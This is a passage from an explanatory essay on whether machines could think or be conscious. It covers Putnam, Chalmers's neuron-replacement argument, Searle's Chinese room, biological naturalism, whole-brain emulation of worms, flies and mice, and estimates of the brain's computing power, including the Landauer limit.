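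None of this refutes dualism, since a soul might do something that no puzzle measures. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. If AI systems fail it at first, that will show a limit of the programs people have written so far, as the 30 per cent score did in 2024.

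## Does thinking depend on what a brain is made of?

A physicalist can still doubt that a computer could think. Minds may be physical and still need certain materials, because some physical processes depend on particular chemicals. Digestion, for example, needs acid to unfold the proteins in a meal and enzymes to cut them up. A computer could model every molecule involved without digesting any food.

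Digestion does not require a living stomach. Food scientists have built artificial stomachs from glass and flexible tubing, and these break down real food once someone adds acid and enzymes. The stomach's wall can therefore be made of other materials, but the chemistry is still necessary. Substrate independence is the claim that neurons are like the wall, so thinking could also happen in something made of other materials. Physicalism could be true even if this claim is false, so the claim needs its own evidence.

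### Multiple realisation

In the 1960s many physicalists held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, as water is H₂O. Putnam objected in 1967 that if pain were one particular physical and chemical state, then people, reptiles, octopuses and any aliens that feel pain would all have to share that state. He thought it far more likely that a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in different physical states. Philosophers call the idea that different physical states can produce the same mental state multiple realisation. Putnam concluded that hungry creatures share a functional state, and his argument did much to make functionalism popular. He later gave up functionalism, partly because he came to think that people could share a belief without sharing a functional state either. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about a third of philosophers favoured functionalism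 about consciousness, more than any rival view.

The octopus is weaker evidence for silicon minds than it seems, because its nerve cells work much like human ones. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out their equations for the nerve impulse by experimenting on squid, which are relatives of the octopus. Putnam's example shows that differently wired brains can be hungry, but it doesn't show that something without neurons can be.

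The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realisation is common even among brains. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue that a physical difference counts only if it changes how the job gets done. Steel and aluminium corkscrews pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal does not count, but a difference in lever mechanism does.

They apply this standard to experiments that seem to support Putnam. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported on ferrets in which surgeons had rerouted nerves from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see with that part, so two kinds of brain tissue seemed able to do the same job. But the rewired tissue had developed a structure like that of normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply than usual. This looks more like the same mechanism growing in a new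 place than a second mechanism for vision.

These doubts weaken the possibility argument less than they seem to. A chip that copied a neuron's workings exactly would be like the aluminium corkscrew, the same mechanism in another material. Polger and Shapiro would not count it as multiple realisation, but it would still be a silicon neuron. Some mental tasks clearly have several mechanisms, since people, abacuses, brass gears and transistors can all multiply. It is not known how many other mental tasks have more than one mechanism.

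### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) proposes a law that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whether they are made of silicon or anything else. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The law applies when this description is detailed enough to determine how the system would behave.

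Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon copy of a person with the same organisation would feel nothing. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into the copy gradually. They would replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then replace its neighbour and connect the two chips directly, and so on until no neurons were left. The person would behave the same throughout. Since experience would be present at the start and absent at the end, it would have to either vanish at a single step or fade.

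If experience vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron with a chip would take a person from full experience to none, and surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this.

If experience faded, there would be a patient halfway through the change, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe admires the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a distant rumble. Joe is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Some people with brain damage insist they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

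Searle instead imagined that, at the halfway stage, the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could produce that horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and the chips are doing exactly what the neurons they replaced did.

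The fading argument leaves open whether a silicon brain might have *different* experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. Chalmers has a second argument against this. If surgeons replaced the brain a tenth at a time and red became blue along the way, at least one step would have to change the color enough to notice. He imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between it and the original tissue. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple change from red to blue and back again for the patient. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient would never notice the change, even while staring at the apple.

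#### Where a critic can get off

A critic can deny that a rational person must notice such changes. Block objects that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Chalmers specifies that the chips preserve everything the patient says and judges, so if experience depends on living tissue, it should change while the judgements stay the same, as happens to Joe. For the same reason, doing the experiment would settle very little. Chalmers says the patient would certainly report no change, but the patient would report this whichever theory was true.

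Chalmers's best answer is that the same doubt applies to ordinary brains, whose molecules are always changing in ways that make no difference to their organisation. If experience could change unnoticed when silicon replaces a neuron, perhaps everybody's experience is changing unnoticed now. A biological theorist can reply that swapping a living cell's molecules for similar ones is a much smaller change than removing the cell. That is reasonable, but the theorist must then explain which physical differences matter.

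The other option is to deny that the chips are possible. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change how a brain works and behaves, because a neuron does much more than pass on electrical signals. Chalmers replies that if silicon cannot reproduce a neuron's role, then no silicon system has a brain's organisation, so his principle, which applies only to systems with that organisation, is not refuted. But this reply makes the principle less useful. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with every possible conscious system being made of neurons and similar cells.

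The thought experiment therefore makes it hard to deny that a silicon brain would be conscious, but doesn't prove that it would be. The argument that it would be intelligent assumes far less, because it needs no premise about experience. If the chips are possible, the patient ends up with a silicon brain and can still do a tax return. The chips would not have to copy neurons exactly. Real neurons are noisy and some die, so a brain can evidently stay intelligent without every cell performing perfectly.

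### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument instead starts with a program that already behaves intelligently. In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though that was not in the story. Some researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories.

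In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines running a computer program by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to others. To the people outside, the batches are background information, a story and questions about the story, but he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand any of the Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

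The general argument behind the story is that a program deals with symbols only by their form, or syntax, while thoughts have content, or semantics, meaning that they are about things. On this argument, form alone does not produce content, so a program alone does not produce a mind. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 67 per cent of philosophers said that the room does not understand Chinese and 18 per cent that it does.

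#### The systems reply

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, understands Chinese, just as a brain understands English even though no single neuron does.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. He finds it absurd that a second mind might be in his head, since it would have only rules for following one squiggle with another.

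In his answer to the systems reply, Searle assumes that if he does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. That does not follow. His immune system, for example, can distinguish strains of flu that he cannot. Similarly, a Mac can run a simulated Atari console that runs games the Mac cannot run directly. Still, the systems reply shows only that asking the man will not settle whether the room understands Chinese.

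It is also hard to imagine the room at its proper scale. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation a second, without sleep, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce one. In 1990 the Churchlands made a related point with the example of someone who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and might conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves far too slowly to produce visible light. The example shows that we can learn little from failing to see understanding in a slow, simple case of symbol manipulation, though it does not prove that symbol manipulation produces understanding.

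#### Robots and water pipes

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Its symbol for a hamburger would then have some connection with hamburgers. Searle says this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also argues that if he were inside the robot, he would not know that some of the symbols he received came from the camera, or that some of those he sent out moved the arms.

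He is right about the concession, and many functionalists happily make it. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes the view that mental states depend on causes and effects from the stronger view that they depend only on computations. Someone who holds the weaker view can insist that it matters that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots can throw water balloons and cook turkeys. They can accept Searle's conclusion about programs and still expect a robot run by a computer to have a mind.

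The reply to Searle most relevant to whole brain emulation is that a computer would understand Chinese if it simulated the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining a man who turns valves on a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces answers in Chinese, but Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand them. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

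Chalmers uses almost the same picture to argue for the opposite conclusion. He imagines replacing neurons with tiny people who do the same jobs. Fewer and fewer people then do the work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person remains, consulting and updating the records. This is more or less the Chinese room. If experience survives each step, it survives in the room, although it does not belong to the person doing the work. Finding the pipes ridiculous and finding the gradual steps convincing both rest mostly on intuition. Chalmers observes that, if we did not know better, it would seem equally odd that 100 billion neurons could be conscious.

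#### What Searle allows

Searle thinks that machines can think, although people often cite his Chinese room as an argument that they cannot. He counts brains as machines, and he thinks an artefact could also think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. A different chemistry might work too, as it might in the brains of intelligent Martians, and he considers this an empirical question. When critics suggested that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has, he did not object. He denies only that a machine could understand *just by* running the right program.

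Searle also does not deny that a computer could behave intelligently. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he says it is obvious that a computer can simulate the operations of a brain, and his Chinese room argument assumes a program that answers perfectly. If intelligence is defined as what a system can do, the room discusses stories in Chinese as intelligently as a native speaker. His objection is about understanding and consciousness.

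### When is a simulation the real thing?

Searle argues that we have no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, since a simulated storm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down. But some simulations do what the original does. A simulated computer computes, a simulated abacus gives real sums, and *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* adds that a simulated Atari console lets people play real games.

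Chess is a better test than a storm, because people used to regard it as a mark of intelligence. A program that simulated a grandmaster's choice of moves would actually play chess and beat its opponents. The same holds for proving a theorem or translating a letter. Success in each of these tasks depends on whether the output is right for the input, whereas a storm has to move actual air and water.

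Some abilities fall in between, because they have physical effects but a program needs only the right connections to produce them. A program that simulates a pilot can move a real aeroplane only when it is connected to the controls, as an autopilot is. Most intellectual work is like either chess or flying in this respect. A program with suitable hands could even have a surgeon's skill.

None of these examples settles whether experience is more like addition or more like digestion. Saying that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person does not settle it either, because that assumes simulated people can feel.

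Searle also argues that computation is never part of a system's physics, because a state counts as a 0 or a 1 only if someone treats it as one. He claims that the molecules in the wall behind him move in some pattern that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, so under some description the wall is running it. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* (Worden, 2025) similarly argues that a computer cannot be conscious, because the information needed to interpret its voltages lies outside it. Worden infers that brains must do something besides compute.

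Searle's wall does not run WordStar, because running the program also requires that a different keystroke would have produced a different result. Chalmers builds such dependencies into his definition of functional organisation. Searle accepts that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but maintains that computation would still depend on an observer. People do choose to read a certain voltage as a 1, but whether that voltage opens a valve doesn't depend on their choice. An autopilot keeps a plane level whether or not anyone interprets its circuits. A functionalist can therefore say that minds depend on the pattern of causes, however people label it.

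### The biological case today

People disagree about whether computers could be conscious. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. The leading sceptics now argue more from details of how brains work than from thought experiments.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not claim to prove this, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely if AI keeps developing as it is now, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

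Part of his case is that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by diffusing through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed in 2023 that neurons fire some of their impulses to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, so a single impulse may both carry a signal and protect the cell. Cao attributes this overlap of functions to evolution, which builds on whatever is already there, so that over time the parts come to depend on one another in ways no engineer would choose.

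Seth also draws on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation. Ordinary software can outlast the computer it runs on because it runs the same way on another one. This requires keeping every 0 and 1 reliable, which takes energy. A brain may save energy by exploiting the quirks of its own cells. If so, its way of computing would not work on any other hardware and would be lost when the brain died.

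Silicon can behave like this too. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. Some of the designs depended on where components lay in relation to the power supply, and others worked only near a certain temperature, so nobody could simply have copied them to another chip. But an ordinary circuit can tell the same tones apart on any chip, so the ability itself does not depend on the material of a particular chip. Brains may be similar, since teachers pass on long division to pupils whose neurons differ from their own in many ways. Mortal computation is therefore a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain, but a much smaller one to building something else that is equally intelligent.

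#### Life and feeling

In Seth's own theory of experience, perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body, where the brain's main job is to keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits. He suggests that emotions are how this regulation feels, and that a bare sense of being alive may underlie every other experience. Regulation continues down to individual cells, which, unlike computers, constantly rebuild themselves and maintain their own boundaries.

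This is a plausible account of why human experience is so full of hunger, fear and pain, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could have experiences. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that simulated regulation is physically different from biological regulation, but argues that this alone does not make biology necessary, because different processes can perform similar functions. To show that biology is necessary, Seth would need evidence that experience depends on metabolism itself rather than on the regulation it supports.

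Bekkers and Ciaunica tie consciousness much more closely to life by distinguishing two senses of "experience". The first is the usual sense, in which there is something it is like to see red. The second is the process of living through events and holding oneself together, which continues even in dreamless sleep. They compare the first to waves and the second to the pool of water the waves need, and they use "consciousness" for the second. In that sense a computer is not conscious because it is not alive, but this follows mostly from their choice of word. It is still an open question whether a computer could have experience in the first sense, and they respond that such experience would be so unlike ours that it should have another name.

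#### Meat machines

Block has a different reason for caution. He once used a logic gate made from cats, mice and cheese to illustrate that computation doesn't depend on particular hardware. The gate can perform the same logical operation as an electronic one, so both have the same computational description. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block argues that such descriptions may leave out something consciousness requires. He distinguishes the computational roles in a brain from the biological mechanisms that fill them, and says most theories of consciousness cover only the roles.

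A sophisticated AI is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, but a worse one if biological mechanisms do. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block accepts that a mechanism may itself consist of lower-level computations, but he argues that at some level below these there is something that does not compute.

Functionalists respond by asking what the mechanism contributes. If replacing it changes nothing that a system does, says or remembers, then no behavioural experiment could reveal a loss of experience. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, adds that nobody understands how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and he knows of no difference between them that would explain why only one could be. This puts the burden of proof on Block, but it does not show that he is wrong. Human brains are the only systems whose consciousness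 people can confirm from their own experience, and they have both the roles and the mechanisms, so they cannot show whether the roles alone are enough.

Besides sending signals from cell to cell, brains have large-scale rhythms and electrical fields, and Godfrey-Smith suspects that these patterns are part of what experience is. A computer that simulated them would store numbers describing the fields, but its own circuits would produce quite different ones. On his view, an artefact could be conscious if it had the right physical activity and not just a description of it. This gives little reason to doubt that software could be intelligent, because a program can include any effect the fields have on which neurons fire. If they have none, it can leave them out without changing the behaviour.

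#### Energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard's objection applies to thinking in general. In a 2022 paper he argued that all real information processing needs energy, and that the amount depends on the material doing it. Functionalists tend to ignore this because an abstract Turing machine uses no energy. An animal that takes too long or uses too much energy to recognise a predator can get eaten, however good its algorithm. Thagard concludes that substrate independence is false and that people should stop using it to argue that AI is feasible.

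Thagard is right that some materials could not support a mind in practice. A computer made of water pipes might cover a continent and take centuries to answer a question. But that doesn't mean only one material will work. Mechanical calculators and pocket calculators use very different amounts of energy to get the same sum. Thagard's argument weakens the claim that material makes no difference, and makes practical feasibility depend on how much energy, space and time a material requires. It gives no reason to think that physical law forbids an intelligent computer.

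#### Could some intelligence be biological?

Seth mostly exempts intelligence from his argument because he too defines it by what a system does. He says computers really do play chess, or at least a version of it.

He leaves open the possibility that some kinds of intelligence depend on features of living bodies that no computer can simulate well enough, and he mentions Levin's Platonic patterns as one way this might happen. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel discusses the related idea that familiar kinds of computers may be unable to achieve some kind of sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. He treats this idea as one of two main versions of biological naturalism but does not find it compelling.

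This claim can be tested, unlike a claim about hidden experience. If nitric oxide or electrical fields matter to intelligence in a way that cannot be simulated, then models that omit or approximate them should fail at particular tasks, even when more detail is added. Until somebody identifies such a task, the possibility is a reason to build better models of nervous systems and see what they can do.

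## Simulated nervous systems and the computing power of a brain

Neuroscientists already model whole nervous systems, though only those of small animals in any detail. The most ambitious goal of this work is whole brain emulation, on which Chalmers's emulation argument relies. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a roadmap for it, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field's progress up to September 2025.

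Researchers in this field use "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does. A simulation, in their sense, only has to match what a system does, but an emulation must also go through the same internal steps at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

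### From a brain to a program

Scanning a brain in enough detail destroys it, so researchers first record what activity they can from the living animal. They then preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

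The modellers next choose equations for how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage, and without them it drifts back to a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and use equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's for the ion channels in each compartment.

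Finally, a computer runs the model, ideally with a simulated body and surroundings, and the researchers check it against the animal. A good emulation should predict recordings not used to build it. It should also behave like the animal, and switching off a given neuron should have the same effect in both.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could do all this without understanding how a brain produces intelligence, if they had a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If so, emulation avoids Deutsch's complaint that the builders of AGI lack the necessary theory. But somebody still has to know which details belong in the database. The New Atlantis made this objection in 2009 to a simulation that news reports had compared to a cat's brain. The simulation included the neurons' electrical spikes but left out most of what happens inside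 the neurons, and its builders had not shown that the omitted details were irrelevant.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, which shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells). The work took 15 years and combined slices from several worms.

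Forty years later nobody has a complete emulation of the worm, which sceptics reasonably find embarrassing. This is mainly because the wiring was only a small part of what modellers needed to know. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, built a simulated body and nervous system that could crawl. But researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow values from other species. In the version it described in 2018, the neurons drove the muscles but received no feedback from the body.

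BAAIWorm, a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, does include this feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The team checked its model neurons against electrical recordings from five real neurons, and chose values for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. The properties of the synapses were mostly unknown, so an optimisation program searched for values that made the neurons' activity rise and fall together as it does in real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. BAAIWorm does not reproduce other things that real worms do, such as sleeping, looking for mates and learning to avoid smells that they associate with harm.

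One omission known to matter is neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can pass between neurons with no synapse between them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by switching on single neurons with light and watching the others. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because neurons were also communicating outside the synapses.

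### The fruit fly

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, after 33 person-years of proofreading, the FlyWire collaboration published a full connectome with more than 50 million synapses. That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome into a working model of about 127,400 neurons.

The connections and the number of synapses in each came from the connectome. Nearly everything else was an estimate. Shiu's team used software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. They modelled the neurons with simple integrate-and-fire equations and fitted one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they applied to the whole brain. They chose this strength so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent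 of its maximum rate.

They then activated the model's taste and touch neurons and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming the antennae. Shiu is also an author of the 2025 survey, which reports these figures. Nobody could fit 164 results by adjusting one number, so the wiring must contain much of the information. But the tests covered only two simple behaviours. The model has no body, its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it leaves out gap junctions and learning.

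Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system in 2024. They repeated the connections from small reconstructed regions across 721 columns, which gave about 45,000 neurons. They then adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect movement in film clips. Model neurons came to respond most strongly to particular directions of movement, as the corresponding neurons do in real flies, although the team had not trained them on recordings from flies.

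Videos of simulated flies walking and flying are easy to mistake for emulations. A model by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) has a realistic body, but an ordinary artificial neural network controls it. The network learned to imitate real flies, and its connections do not come from a fly's brain.

### Mouse cortex and larger models

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody can record most of them at once, partly because brain tissue scatters light. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the surrounding cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The map contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

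In 2020, before the full map was available, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They estimated the types and numbers of cells from anatomy, inferred the connections from many separate experiments, and adjusted the connection strengths until the firing matched recordings from live mice. In response to drifting stripes, the model's neurons fired at realistic rates and responded most strongly to particular directions. Three years later, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the electrical currents in different layers of the model did not match those in real cortex. They had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas, so a model can evidently reproduce a brain's firing without having the right connections.

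Models of this kind reproduce activity in a patch of cortex, but none yet produces the behaviour of a whole mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the rest of the mouse brain would take about twenty of the fastest electron microscopes roughly four years. Proofreading the map could have cost more than $1 billion at earlier prices, but a 2025 program called PATHFINDER reportedly makes proofreaders 84 times as productive. Scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes at current speeds, and the uncompressed images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's digital storage.

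Researchers have nevertheless run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons were in each three-millimetre block and how likely the blocks were to connect, but the scans did not show which neuron connected to which. Their simulation shows that computers can handle a network of this size, but not that the network works like a human brain. The New Atlantis pointed out that the builders of the cat simulation could have reached "human scale" on the same computer just by making each neuron simpler.

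### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A tiny circuit shows why the same wiring can produce very different behaviour. Imagine a group of neurons that excites itself. Without the feedback, its activity would fade over a time τ, and the feedback replaces a fraction *w* of what is lost. Activity that starts at *x*<sub>0</sub> then follows

*x*(*t*) = *x*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>−(1−*w*)*t*/τ</sup>.

If τ is a tenth of a second and *w* is 0.9, the activity fades over about one second. If *w* is 0.99, it takes ten seconds, so strengthening the connection by a tenth makes the circuit's memory ten times as long. If *w* is 1.1, the activity grows until something else stops it, even though the wiring diagram is the same in all three cases.

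Electron microscope images give some clues about the strength of synapses. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But the images show little about which ion channels and receptors a neuron has, and they often don't show gap junctions.

Recording activity helps to fill the gaps, but many combinations of settings can produce the same activity, as the mouse model showed. Modellers learn more by switching on one neuron and measuring the effect on the others. Testing every pair in a fly would take about 20 billion measurements, which is impossible in practice. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs share a synapse, though, so Pospisil and colleagues (2024) argue that the connectome could cut the number of possible interactions about ten-thousandfold. That would leave roughly two million, still a very large experiment but a possible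 one. Testing only those pairs would miss neurons that influence each other only through neuropeptides.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Computing power is usually measured in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Each operation is a step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a human brain ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s, depending on how much detail the emulation needs.

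An AGI would not have to emulate a brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this.

He relies most on estimating the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. This gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The low end corresponds to 10<sup>14</sup> synapses that each receive one signal every ten seconds, with one operation per signal. The high end corresponds to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, one signal a second and 100 operations per signal.

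He also took the computing power that artificial systems use to approximate parts of the nervous system they can already imitate, such as the retina and the visual cortex, and scaled it up to the whole brain. He trusts this method less, because the retina may not be typical and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. A third method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He briefly discusses a fourth, which uses the rate at which parts of the brain communicate.

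Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 per cent. He warned that the evidence is far from conclusive, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

When Carlsmith wrote, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could do 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. By 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a theoretical speed of more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at reduced precision, or about 10<sup>15</sup> per chip. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip therefore has the raw speed of a human brain, and the cluster has the raw speed of 100,000 brains.

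Memory is a tighter constraint. Storing a single 32-bit number for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses takes 400 terabytes, which would fill about 1,400 of the largest chips that Zanichelli and colleagues list. The chips must also exchange data constantly, and for two decades chip speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it can reduce the load. Most simulations update every synapse every tenth of a millisecond, so a synapse that receives one signal a second is updated 10,000 times for each signal.

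These comparisons make it hard to argue that thinking machines are impossible because computers are too slow. But as Carlsmith stresses, they do not show that anyone knows what program to run.

### The Landauer limit

The brain's energy supply limits how much computing it can do, whatever its synapses are computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information always releases heat. Before the erasure, the bit could be in either of two physical states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The basic laws of physics do not let two different states of the world become the same state, so the lost distinction has to survive somewhere in the surroundings, as heat. The minimum amount is

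*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

If a computer can match the brain using no more than one floating point operation for each bit the brain erases, then 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed bounds of this kind, though he does not consider the method conclusive.

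The brain probably works far below this limit. Zanichelli and colleagues use an estimate that a single spike in a blowfly neuron uses about nine million molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. At about 8 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules per molecule, that is enough energy to erase 250 million bits, and a spike surely conveys far fewer.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle calculate without erasing any. A brain could therefore carry out more steps than the limit suggests if most of them were reversible, but this is implausible for warm tissue that turns nearly all its energy into heat.

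The more serious gap is that the limit applies to the computing a brain does, and simulating the brain's physics may take much more. A glass of water at room temperature uses no power, so by the same reasoning it erases no bits, yet no computer could track all its molecules. If intelligence depended on the exact movements of the brain's molecules, 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s might be far too little.

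Landauer's limit also applies to the machines people might build. Sandberg and Bostrom's most demanding emulation, at 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second, would need at least 3 gigawatts at body temperature even if each operation erased only one bit. That is the output of about three large nuclear reactors, and real chips would need vastly more. Real-time emulation at the finest level of detail is therefore hopeless on anything like present hardware.

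Landauer's limit would allow a machine that needs only Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s to use far less power than an H100, which uses about 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, the minimum would be about 0.03 watts, so chips could in principle become more than 20,000 times as efficient.

### What would failure show?

If nobody ever manages to emulate a mammal's brain because measuring all its synapses is too difficult, Chalmers's premise that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain before long would be false. This failure would be much weaker evidence against machine intelligence, because an AGI only has to be able to do the work a brain does, without reproducing the workings of a particular brain as an emulation must. Pocket calculators, for example, multiply without modeling neurons.

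Difficulty emulating a nervous system is still evidence, though weak, against other ways of building a thinking machine. If the worm's behaviour turned out to depend on hundreds of kinds of molecule in ways that no simpler model could capture, human intelligence might depend on as much detail, and a simpler design might fail too. But the fly results suggest otherwise, since a model that ignored most of the chemistry predicted two behaviours well.

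The failures so far are poor evidence that brains do something no computer can simulate, because every model has left out things that are known to matter and that a computer could include. A much better test would be to measure nearly everything in a small animal before simulating it. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for the worm by systematically stimulating its neurons until they knew how each one responds to its inputs. Nobody has yet collected such data, but if a model built from them still could not learn to avoid a smell, and adding more detail did not help, biologists would have good reason to suspect that something in the worm resists simulation.

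## Arguments that more than engineering is missing

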